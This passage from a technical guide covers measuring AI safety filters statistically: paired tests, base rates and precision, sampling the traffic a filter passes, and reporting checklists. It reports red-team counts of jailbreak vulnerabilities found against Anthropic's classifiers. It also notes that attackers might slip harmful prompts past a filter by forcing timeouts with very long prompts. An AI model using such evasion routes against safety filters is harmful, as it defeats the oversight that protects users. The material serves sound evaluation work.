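Readers therefore can't run the test if a paper publishes only the totals. The exact test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all favor the same filter. If A wrongly flags 3 of the 120 harmless prompts and B wrongly flags 1, they disagree on at most four, so the test can't establish a difference in false alarms. Like the Wilson interval, the McNemar test assumes that the prompts are independent, so including rewordings of the same request would make its p-value too small.

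### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong check

Two filters can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is an unreliable way to compare them. In the example, the Wilson intervals overlap considerably, running from 85.0% to 95.9% for A and from 77.9% to 91.5% for B. The intervals would be the same if the filters had disagreed on only six cases and A had won all six, yet in that case the McNemar test does find a difference.

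Overlap is too strict a check even when the filters are tested on separate prompts. If both rates have a standard error s, the intervals stop overlapping only when the rates differ by 2 × 1.96 × s, or 3.9s. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, though, so a difference of 2.8s is already significant at the 5% level. When both filters see the same prompts, the variance of the difference is

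s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

where ρ is the correlation between their results. Filters that find the same prompts hard have a positive ρ, which makes the difference more precise still.

Intervals can also measure different things. Kramár and colleagues' intervals for probes measure how much the result would vary if they trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while their intervals for language models measure the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. Whether a probe's interval overlaps a language model's is therefore only weak evidence of which filter would do better on new prompts.

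Goehausen and Sousa treat a difference between filters as within noise if the competitor's published score falls inside their own filter's interval. This test ignores the uncertainty in the competitor's score. For competitors tested on fewer prompts, they draw random subsets of that size from their own results. On ILION-Bench, they draw 380 of 400 prompts and get an interval for F1 from 83.7% to 85.5%, which is 1.8 points wide. Any two such subsets share nearly all their prompts, so their scores barely differ. For comparison, an ordinary interval for a catch rate of 84% on 400 prompts is about seven points wide.

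### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of twenty filters takes 190 tests. If all the filters were equally good and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the team would expect nine or ten "significant" differences. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It is often stricter than necessary, especially when all the comparisons use the same prompts.

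Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which uses the logical links between comparisons. Suppose a team compares three filters in pairs and gets p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. The team multiplies the smallest by three, giving 0.03, so that pair counts as different. If two filters differ, the third can't equal both of them, so at most one of the two remaining pairs can be truly equal, and the team doesn't need to multiply their p-values. The second pair therefore also counts as different at 0.03, whereas Bonferroni would have raised its p-value to 0.09.

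With 30 or more prompts, another option is the Romano-Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to account for how closely the comparisons are related. For intervals, Arawjo uses the Šidák correction, which widens each one so that every interval contains its true difference in about 95% of samples. With three pairs, each is a 98.3% interval, since 0.95^(1/3) is 0.983.

A team can also make fewer comparisons. If it only wants to know whether a new filter beats the one it already uses, it can name that comparison in advance and skip the correction for multiple comparisons.

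### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Counts of rare events are easy to overinterpret because the denominators are large. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack several versions of their safety filters, and counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack strategy succeeded on more than five of eight target questions. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older system, and 2 in 226,000 against one with the new exchange classifier. The older system's rate was 2.1 times as high.

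An exact interval for this ratio starts from the total of 15 vulnerabilities. If the older system's true rate is R times the newer one's, the chance that any given vulnerability belongs to the older system is

q = 695R / (695R + 226)

The Clopper-Pearson interval for 13 out of 15 puts q between 59.5% and 98.3%. Solving for R gives

R = q / (1 − q) × 226 / 695

which runs from about 0.5 to 19. The older system could be nineteen times as vulnerable as the newer one, or only half as vulnerable. If the two systems had equal rates, the older one would account for at least 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

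The paper also gives counts for two later systems. The last two columns compare the older system's rate with each newer one's.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Ratio | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | | |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 2.1 | 0.5 to 19 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 2.1 | 0.7 to 7.6 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.7 | 0.6 to 157 |

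Every interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a ratio of 2.3, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.5. All three ratios suggest an improvement, but they aren't independent evidence because they use the same 13 vulnerabilities from the older system.

These intervals treat every query as an independent attempt, but queries from the same attacker are related, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The conditions also differed. The older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this difference to matter much. They also changed the payments and the target questions for the two-stage system.

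The number of vulnerabilities, not the number of queries, limits the comparison. Even if the queries were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference would require about 70 vulnerabilities in total, or roughly 2.5 million queries against each system at the observed rates.

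## From test results to live traffic

In the team's test, 57 of the 60 prompts that the filter flagged were harmful, a precision of 95%. But the team had made a third of its test prompts harmful. The share in live traffic may be closer to one in 1,000, in which case most of the filter's flags would be wrong.

### Precision by Bayes' rule

Let π be the base rate, meaning the harmful share of the traffic, S the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate. Harmful prompts that the filter flags make up a share πS of all traffic, and harmless prompts that it flags make up (1 − π)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

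precision = πS / ( πS + (1 − π)F )

Bayes' rule gives the invented filter's precision on live traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a million prompts include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter catches 950 of them. It also wrongly flags 2.5% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, or 24,975. Only 950 of its 25,925 flags are correct, a precision of 3.7%.

| Base rate | Harmful prompts caught per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
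|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 22,500 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 24,750 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 24,975 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 24,998 | 0.38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 25,000 | 0.04% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every case. A better catch rate would raise precision only slightly. When one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that caught every harmful prompt would have a precision of 3.8%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise precision to 7.1%. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about the base rate times the catch rate, which is 0.095% here.

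The classic statement of this problem in computer security is Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than the detection rate does. He also expected the person watching the alarms to learn to ignore them, even if there were few enough to investigate.

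### How uncertain the 3.7% is

With only 120 harmless prompts, the filter's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 7.1%. Putting those two limits into the formula gives a precision of 10% at best and 1.3% at worst. This calculation holds the catch rate at 95% and the base rate at one in 1,000, but a short simulation can vary both along with the false-alarm rate.

1. Draw a catch rate from its Bayesian posterior, the beta distribution with parameters 58 and 4.
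2. Draw a false-alarm rate from a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 118.
3. Draw a base rate from a distribution that describes what the team knows about its traffic.
4. Calculate the precision, repeat the whole process 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results.

With the base rate fixed at one in 1,000, the range is about 1.3% to 9.4%, so uncertainty about the catch rate barely widens it. If the team instead draws the base rate from a log-normal distribution with 95% of its probability between one in 3,000 and three in 1,000, a factor of three either way, the range widens to about 0.8% to 13.5%.

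Allowing for an error of a factor of three either way in the base rate is not too pessimistic. A team that labeled 2,000 random messages and found two harmful ones would estimate a base rate of 0.1%, with a Wilson interval from 0.03% to 0.36%.

### Published base rates

Companies rarely publish how much of their traffic is harmful. The clearest figures are those OpenAI gave in October 2025, including the 0.05% for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a million messages would include 500 with such signs. A filter with the invented filter's error rates would catch 475 of them and raise 24,988 false alarms, a precision of 1.9%.

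OpenAI warns that its estimates of these rare events may change materially, because small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the results. A tool that wrongly counted one in every 2,000 harmless messages would produce an estimate of 0.05% even if every message were harmless.

A team also needs a base rate and error rates that all count the same thing, whether messages, conversations or users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. That is three times the share for messages, even though the definition for users is narrower. False alarms also accumulate over a user's messages. If the invented filter checked each message separately and its errors were independent, a harmless user who sent 100 messages would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

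For 2026, the public numbers mostly describe what companies did about harmful use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. A referral count excludes harmful use that OpenAI's systems missed or its reviewers judged less serious, so it can't serve as a base rate. Anthropic's study of conversations that might undermine users' own judgment used a better sample of about 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025. The sample included interactions that no filter had flagged, but the result still depends on the accuracy of the automated tool that analyzed them.

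The harmful share of a dataset is a poor substitute for the base rate in live traffic, even when the dataset comes from real users. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, built a filter for Taiwanese users from data in which 7.18% of prompts are harmful, a share they describe as reflecting real conversations with chatbots. But of the 1,302 harmful prompts, 633 are variants generated by a language model, 621 come from a bulletin board, and only 48 come from the chatbot logs. Those logs held 21,012 distinct prompts, so the harmful share was 0.23%, or somewhat more if the unread prompts include harmful ones. The invented filter would have a precision of 75% at a base rate of 7.18% and 8% at a base rate of 0.23%.

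### What happens after a flag

At a precision of 3.7%, the filter raises 26 false alarms for every harmful prompt it catches. Acting on its flags is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one harmful prompt outweighs the harm of acting on 26 false alarms, which depends on the action.

The cheapest action is to run a second, better filter. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a two-stage system as

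total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. They ignore harmful traffic because they assume it is a negligible share of the total. If the first stage costs 0.1% as much as the second and passes on 5.5% of messages, the total is 5.6% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works this way. Its first stage, a probe, sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole refuses 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred of the first stage's flags therefore lead to a refusal, and users never notice the others.

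Suppose the team adds a second filter that flags 95% of the harmful prompts the first one catches and 1% of its false alarms. Out of a million prompts, both filters flag about 902 harmful and 250 harmless ones, so precision rises from 3.7% to 78% while the overall catch rate falls to 90%. The team has to measure the second filter's error rates on prompts that the first one flagged, because the harmless prompts in that group look harmful, and a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low.

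Switching a user to a weaker model disrupts their work more than a silent second check but less than a refusal. Anthropic does this with biology requests to Claude Fable 5, and it accepted many false alarms from the start because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. At launch, Anthropic said all the model's safeguards together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

People can also do the second check, but they soon run out of time. At one minute per flag, reviewers would need 432 hours to check the invented filter's flags for every million prompts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the messages it has to read.

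Low precision isn't tolerable when a flag alone leads to a ban or a report to the police. At OpenAI, people review flagged accounts before the company refers them to the police, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected an account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. Reviewers banned the account but didn't refer it to the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. A second check can reduce false alarms, but it can also dismiss real threats that the filter caught, and one miss may do far more damage than many needless referrals.

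Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans equal 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and users who do appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case. The bans also cover other violations, such as using the service from an unsupported region, so they don't measure the performance of one filter.

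### Whether the two rates carry over

The precision formula assumes that the catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same in live traffic as in the test, but live traffic usually contains different kinds of harmful and harmless prompts.

In an unusually direct check of false-alarm rates, Cunningham and colleagues set two filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then measured both on Anthropic's own traffic. One refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. WildChat gave the right order of magnitude, which is good enough for many purposes, but it overestimated the second filter's rate by a factor of 2.6. The two filters had equal refusal rates on WildChat but differed almost twofold in production.

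The match can be much worse for a product with specialized users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues report that their filters against chemical-weapons requests raised refusals only slightly in general traffic but more noticeably on chemistry questions. A company that makes a tutor for chemistry students shouldn't rely on the general figure.

The base rate and the false-alarm rate may also rise together. A service that gets many harmful requests about explosives will probably also get many innocent ones from miners, novelists and students. Its precision will then be lower than the table suggests for its base rate.

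There is no comparable test of whether the catch rate carries over to live traffic, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful messages in it. Axelsson was already wary of results from familiar data. When one of his sources reported intrusion detectors with low false-alarm rates, he noted that one could object that their developers had trained them on data very similar to the test data.

An error in the false-alarm rate mainly affects precision, while an error in the catch rate mainly affects how many harmful prompts the filter misses. Suppose the invented filter's false-alarm rate is only 0.9% in live traffic, because borderline prompts are rarer there than in the test. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, its precision is then 9.6% instead of 3.7%. Now suppose the false-alarm rate matches the test but the catch rate is 81% instead of 95%. Precision only falls to 3.1%, but the filter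 misses 190 harmful prompts per million prompts instead of 50.

### A bound that needs no labels

Before switching a filter on, a team can run it in shadow deployment, which means recording its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. This immediately gives the flag rate, the share of all messages that the filter flags. With r for the flag rate,

r = πS + (1 − π)F, so F = (r − πS) / (1 − π)

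The false-alarm rate can't be higher than r / (1 − π), which is close to r when harm is rare. Suppose the filter flags 300 of 100,000 messages, or 0.3%. Without reading any of them, the team knows that the filter wrongly flagged at most about 0.3% of the harmless ones. If the team also knows that at most 0.1% of messages are harmful, the false-alarm rate is at least 0.2%. To show with a labeled test that the rate is below 0.3%, the team would need about 1,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

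The flag rate also limits precision, which can't exceed π / r. A filter that flags 2.6% of messages when 0.1% are harmful has a precision of at most 3.9%, even if it catches every harmful message.

These bounds become less informative as the flag rate approaches the base rate. If a filter flags 0.05% of messages and 0.05% are harmful, its flags could all be right or all be wrong. The team then has to measure precision directly by reading a random sample of flagged messages. If four of 100 flagged messages are harmful, the Wilson interval for precision runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, about as narrow as the range calculated from all 180 test prompts and an exactly known base rate.

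A low flag rate doesn't show that a filter is good, since a filter that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. The team should sample live traffic over a long enough period and across enough users, because a few heavy users can account for many of the flags.

### Two production figures for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company has published production figures of 0.38% for the first generation and 0.05% for the second. The two figures measure different things, although Cunningham and colleagues present the second as a substantial improvement on the first.

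| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Additional refusals compared with the model without filters | All refusals by the filter |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Traffic | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations from free and paying users | Production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025, in shadow deployment |

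The first figure, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations, represents a net increase of only 19 refusals. If the filters caused 19 refusals and prevented none, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.24% to 0.59%. The difference between counting queries and counting conversations could also explain part of the gap. A filter that refused 0.08% of queries would affect about 0.4% of conversations if each contained five queries and the refusals were independent.

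The second paper includes a fairer comparison. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design, with one filter for prompts and another for answers, and measured a production refusal rate of 0.073%. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, whereas comparing the two headline figures gives a reduction of 87%. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed much more computation.

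False-alarm rates can change greatly during development. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to paid attackers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, while an improved version covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74%. The 0.38% comes from a third set of filters, which covered only chemical weapons and faced automated attacks. Combining the 0.38% with the paid attackers' failure to break the prototype would therefore describe a system that nobody tested.

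Since few users ask for help with weapons, most of these refusals are probably false alarms. Neither paper reports how many were, so the figures are best read as approximate upper limits on the false-alarm rate.

### When only the flags get a second look

Once a filter is running, reviewers usually read only the messages it flags. This lets them measure precision but not the catch rate, because the misses are all among the messages nobody reads. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when a patient's test result affects whether doctors check that the patient is really ill.

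Suppose a filter flags 200 of 100,000 conversations and reviewers find that 160 of the flagged conversations are harmful. The precision is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 74% to 85%. If the team treats every unread conversation as harmless, the catch rate appears to be 160 out of 160, or 100%.

To check this, the team reads a random 500 of the other 99,800 conversations and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful, which is about 600. The catch rate could therefore be as low as

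160 / (160 + 600) = 21%

Even a filter that missed as many harmful conversations as it caught would have about a 45% chance of producing a sample of 500 with no harmful conversations. To show that the catch rate is at least 90%, the team would have to rule out 18 or more misses, which would take a random sample of over 15,000 conversations with none harmful.

The same problem can arise when a test set is built. Chu and colleagues used scores from two existing moderation tools to choose 930 of 21,012 chatbot prompts for people to label. They drew harmless examples from the prompts with low scores. If both tools gave a harmful prompt a low score, it could enter the dataset labeled harmless, and a better filter's correct flag would count as a false alarm.

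Misses are sometimes discovered in other ways. OpenAI had a system to detect banned users who opened new accounts, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. User reports and outside investigations can also reveal misses, though they don't show how many others remain undetected.

### Sampling the unflagged traffic by score

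If the filter produces scores, the team can improve on purely random sampling by reading more of the conversations just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. It divides the unflagged traffic into score bands, samples each band at a different rate, and weights the results:

estimated misses = sum over bands of (conversations in band × harmful share of the band's sample)

Suppose 2,000 of the 99,800 unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold. The team reads 400 of them and finds 10 harmful. Each conversation they read represents five in this band, so the estimate for the band is 50 misses, with an interval from about 27 to 91. About 490 of the original 500 random conversations scored below this band, and none of those was harmful.

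| Score band | Conversations | Read | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 400 | 10 | 50 |
| Lower | 97,800 | 490 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 600 |

The estimated catch rate is now 160 / 210, or 76%, instead of 100%. The team also has ten real misses to study. But the worst case has hardly changed, because the lower band could still contain about 600 misses. If the team had read only 100 conversations from that band, that number would have been about 2,900. Every band needs some random sampling, and the largest band needs a lot of it.

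The filter's own score is also least useful for finding the attacks that fool it completely, since those can score as low as harmless messages. To help find them, the team can run a second filter of a different kind on the unflagged traffic, then read a large share of the conversations it flags and a random sample of those that both filters passed. If the team records each conversation's probability of being selected, it can weight each harmful one by the inverse of that probability and combine all the samples into a single estimate.

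## Reporting the test: what medical standards ask for

A reader who sees only "catches 95% of harmful prompts" can't tell where the prompts came from, who labeled them or when the team set the threshold. Medical journals had the same problem with papers on diagnostic tests. They responded with a list of what every such paper must contain, and most of it applies to safety filters too.

### Why medicine wrote its standards

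A study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers can report the same sensitivity as a study of ordinary patients. Bossuyt and colleagues write that papers often left out the facts readers need to tell such studies apart, such as how researchers found their participants and whether the analysis included all of them. Some researchers also reported results selectively or interpreted them too generously. Research that nobody can appraise or repeat is largely wasted, and doctors may still base decisions on it.

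A group of researchers and editors published the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) in two dozen journals in 2003. They chose items that would help readers judge whether a result was biased and whether it applied to their own patients. The 2015 version has 30 items, arranged in the order of a scientific paper. Several of the items added in that version are meant to restrain authors. A paper must state its hypothesis, because "spin" in the conclusions is more likely without one. It must also give the intended sample size, the registration number, the source of funding, and where to find the full protocol.

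STARD covers reporting only. A team could satisfy all 30 items with a poor study, provided it described the faults honestly.

STARD-AI is the version for tests that use artificial intelligence. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. More than 240 people took part in the rounds of voting that settled its contents. It has 40 items, 18 of them new or modified, and many of those 18 concern data. Under the guideline, authors report where the dataset came from, who annotated it and with what experience, how they trained and validated the system, and whether the test data resemble the population the system is for. They also report commercial interests and whether others can obtain the data and code.

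One research team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* gives a page reference for most items but leaves eight blank, including the intended sample size. A blank may only mean that the item didn't apply or that the information is elsewhere in the paper, but the checklist makes the gap much easier to find.

### Judging whether to trust an estimate

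People who combine many studies into a review use a different tool, QUADAS, to judge those studies. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published its third version, *Quadas-3*, in February 2026. Reviewers first state their question, then define an "ideal test accuracy trial" that would answer it properly, and judge the real studies against it.

For the invented filter, the question might be how many of the harmful English prompts sent to one chatbot it catches. In the ideal trial, the team would draw messages at random from that chatbot's traffic, have experts label every one without seeing the filter's output, run the filter exactly as the product runs it, and include every message in the count. A small team can't do this because harmful messages are too rare in random traffic. But it can write down the ideal trial, list each way its own test differs, and work out whether each difference raises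 or lowers the result.

QUADAS-3 has four domains in which reviewers look for bias.

| Domain | What it covers in medicine | What to look for in a filter test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Which patients entered the study | Where the prompts came from and which ones the team left out |
| Index test | How researchers ran and read the test | Whether the team fixed the threshold before seeing the results |
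| Target condition | How researchers established who had the disease | Whether the labels follow the policy and the labelers worked blind |
| Analysis | How researchers got from the results to the estimate | Whether every prompt counts, and whether related prompts count as independent |

In the first three domains, reviewers also judge applicability, separately from bias. A test on English prompts could be free of bias and still provide little evidence of how well the filter works in a product whose users write in Thai.

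The previous version, QUADAS-2, produced judgments about a whole study. Whiting and colleagues changed the tool so that reviewers judge each estimate separately. According to the University of Bristol's outline, the new version has six phases. Reviewers complete the first two once per review, the next two once per study, and the last two, the assessment and the overall judgment, once for each estimate they have selected.

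Grading each result separately suits filter tests, because one test yields several numbers of very different quality and a single grade would hide the differences. Suppose the team took its harmful prompts from public collections and most of its harmless ones at random from its own traffic. The false-alarm rate on ordinary messages is then close to what the ideal trial would measure, though imprecise. The catch rate is doubtful, since the public prompts may be easier to catch than real ones. The 95% precision can't be used as a forecast for live traffic, because it depends on the team's decision to make a third of the prompts harmful.

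### A checklist for a filter test

The table translates the most useful items, numbered as in STARD-AI. The sample sentences are written as if from the invented team's report, with details made up to fit its 57 catches in 60 and 3 false alarms in 120.

| What to report | STARD-AI item | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 3 | "The filter reads each English prompt to our chatbot and blocks the ones it flags, with no human review." |
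| Eligibility and source of prompts | 7–9, 11 | "The test has 20 harmful prompts from each of three public collections, 80 harmless messages from our February traffic, and 40 borderline harmless prompts that our staff wrote." |
| Random or convenience sample | 10 | "We drew the public prompts and the traffic at random; the borderline prompts are a convenience sample." |
| Who labeled, and whether blind | 12, 17b | "Two trained reviewers labeled every prompt without seeing its source or the filter's verdict, and a third ruled on disagreements." |
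| Threshold | 15c | "We fixed the threshold at 0.50, using 1,000 other harmless messages, before we ran the test." |
| Intended sample size and reason | 22 | "We planned for 180 prompts because that was all our reviewers had time to label, and expected an interval of about six points either side for the catch rate." |
| Unclear and missing results | 19, 20 | "The reviewers stayed divided on six of the harmful prompts, of which the filter caught four. It timed out on one other, which we count as a miss." |
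| Flow diagram | 24 | "We collected 231 prompts, removed 43 duplicates and 8 unreadable ones before running the filter, and tested the remaining 180." |
| Severity of harm and kinds of harmless prompt | 26 | "The filter caught 39 of 40 blatant requests and 18 of 20 subtle ones. All three false alarms were on borderline prompts." |
| Fit to the intended traffic | 28 | "Borderline prompts are a third of our harmless set but about 2% of our harmless traffic. We don't know how many real attacks are subtle." |
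| Two-by-two table | 30 | "Harmful: 57 flagged, 3 passed. Harmless: 3 flagged, 117 passed." |
| Intervals | 31 | "The catch rate is 95% (95% Wilson interval 86% to 98%) and the false-alarm rate 2.5% (0.9% to 7.1%)." |

The intended use comes first because it determines which errors matter. Bossuyt and colleagues distinguish tests by their role, for example triage, where a quick test determines who gets a better one, and replacement, where a new test takes over from an old one. A filter that only sends prompts to a second filter is a triage test, and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% may be acceptable there. The same rate in a filter that blocks users would probably annoy a lot of them.

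With only three misses, even one missing result matters. If the team dropped the prompt that timed out, the catch rate would rise from 95% to 57 out of 59, or 96.6%. How to count a timeout depends on what the chatbot does when the filter fails to respond. If the chatbot answers anyway, a timeout on a harmful prompt is a miss. If it refuses, the harmful prompt is stopped, but a timeout on a harmless prompt becomes a false alarm. Attackers might also learn to cause timeouts, perhaps with very long prompts, and a team that excluded timeouts would then be excluding successful attacks.

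The flow diagram shows how many prompts the team started with, how many it removed, and at which step. Its main use is to reveal removals made after somebody had seen the filter's verdicts. Removing eight unreadable prompts before the test is no cause for concern, but readers should know if the team removed them afterwards and most were prompts the filter had missed.

The two-by-two table takes the least effort to report of any item on the list and may be the most valuable. Readers can use its four counts to compute every measure they want, choose their own interval and recalculate precision for their own base rate, none of which they can do with only an F1 score. Reporting the four counts for each source of prompts also helps, even when they are too small to support separate claims.

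### What to leave out and what to add

Some items have little to do with filters. Medical researchers report how much time passed between the test and the reference standard, and whether anyone treated the patient in between, because a disease can progress or clear up. A stored prompt stays the same, but if the policy changes between labeling and testing, the report should give the policy version. Adverse events from the test have no real counterpart; the nearest is distress among the people who have to read the harmful material. A filter report describes the languages, topics and lengths of the prompts instead of patients' ages and diagnoses.

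Four additions matter more. The first is a fuller description of the filter tested. STARD-AI already requires the software version, but a filter's behavior also depends on the written policy, the threshold and sometimes the company that hosts it. A provider can change any of these without telling its customers. The team could write: "We tested version 2.1 with the policy text of 2 March, through the provider's public interface, on 9 March."

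Readers also need to know what the attackers knew about the filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft of standard terminology from NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A 95% catch rate is stronger evidence for the filter if the people writing the prompts could submit one, see the verdict and try again than if they had never heard of the filter. The invented team would write, "All the harmful prompts are older than the filter, so nobody wrote them to get past it."

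Prompts older than the filter may also be in its training data. STARD-AI covers this only indirectly, through the description of the training, validation and test sets. A filter report should give the result of a search for such overlap: "The developers looked for copies and paraphrases of our prompts in the training data and found two. Without those two, the filter catches 55 of 58 harmful prompts."

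The last addition is whether any prompts are related. STARD has no item for this because most diagnostic studies count each patient once, but filter tests often contain several versions of the same request. If the prompts are unrelated, one sentence is enough to show that the interval needs no adjustment: "The 60 harmful prompts are 60 separate requests, with no shared templates." If they are related, the report should give the number of groups and explain how the interval accounts for them.

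### Do checklists improve reports?

Reporting standards help somewhat. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, Prager, Bowdridge and colleagues (2020) checked 74 studies of bedside ultrasound published after the 2015 list. The average study reported 19.7 of the 30 items, or 66%, and the best reported 25.8 (studies could earn fractions of an item). These scores are a little generous because the reviewers gave credit for items that didn't apply. Papers in journals that had adopted STARD averaged 20.5 items, compared with 18.6 for the others, though the adopting journals may simply attract more careful authors.

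A change of policy at one journal gives better evidence. *Radiology* had long recommended STARD and made reporting checklists compulsory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, scored 39 of the journal's studies from 2015 and 27 from 2019 on 29 of the STARD items. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5. They estimated that the later studies scored 2.2 items higher, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.3. The gain is real but modest, and the policy may not explain all of it, because the study had no second journal to show what would have happened without the change. The reviewers also knew which year each paper came from.

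The single items are more informative than the totals.

| Share of studies that reported | Ultrasound, 2016–2019 | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, consecutive or convenience sample | 55% | 56% | 93% |
| Flow diagram | 43% | 38% | 96% |
| How they handled unclear results | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| How they handled missing data | 34% | 31% | 22% |
| Intended sample size | 34% | 5% | 11% |
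| Two-by-two table | 61% | 5% | 11% |

At *Radiology*, flow diagrams went from a minority of papers to nearly all of them, and descriptions of sampling also became much more common. Reporting of the intended sample size and the two-by-two table changed little. The small declines for unclear and missing results could easily be due to chance. The two reviews' figures for two-by-two tables differ so widely that the reviews probably applied the item differently, so comparing results over time within one journal is more reliable than comparing the columns.

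One plausible reason for the pattern is that researchers can draw a flow diagram after the study is over, but can't truthfully report a planned sample size if they never planned one. The same would apply to fixing a threshold in advance or labeling blind. A filter team will therefore get more from the checklist by filling in most of it before running the test, leaving only the results blank.

### Guidance written for AI evaluations

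Evaluators of AI systems have begun to write their own standards. NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST's list of updates showed no final version as of early December 2026, although the agency had since published drafts on other kinds of evaluation.

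The reporting part of AI 800-2 covers statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims suitably. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals. This goes further than STARD, whose two-by-two table doesn't give enough information for a paired comparison of two filters.

However, the draft is mainly about what models can do, and a safety filter raises different questions. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents object that average accuracy treats all failures as equal. They want reports to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. For a filter, this would mean reporting what the three missed prompts requested, because missing a request for an insult lowers the catch rate by 1.7 points, the same as missing a request for a nerve agent.

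The second document is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI announced the document on 23 July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It explicitly excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. All three exclusions apply to a team testing a safety filter with 180 prompts of its own.

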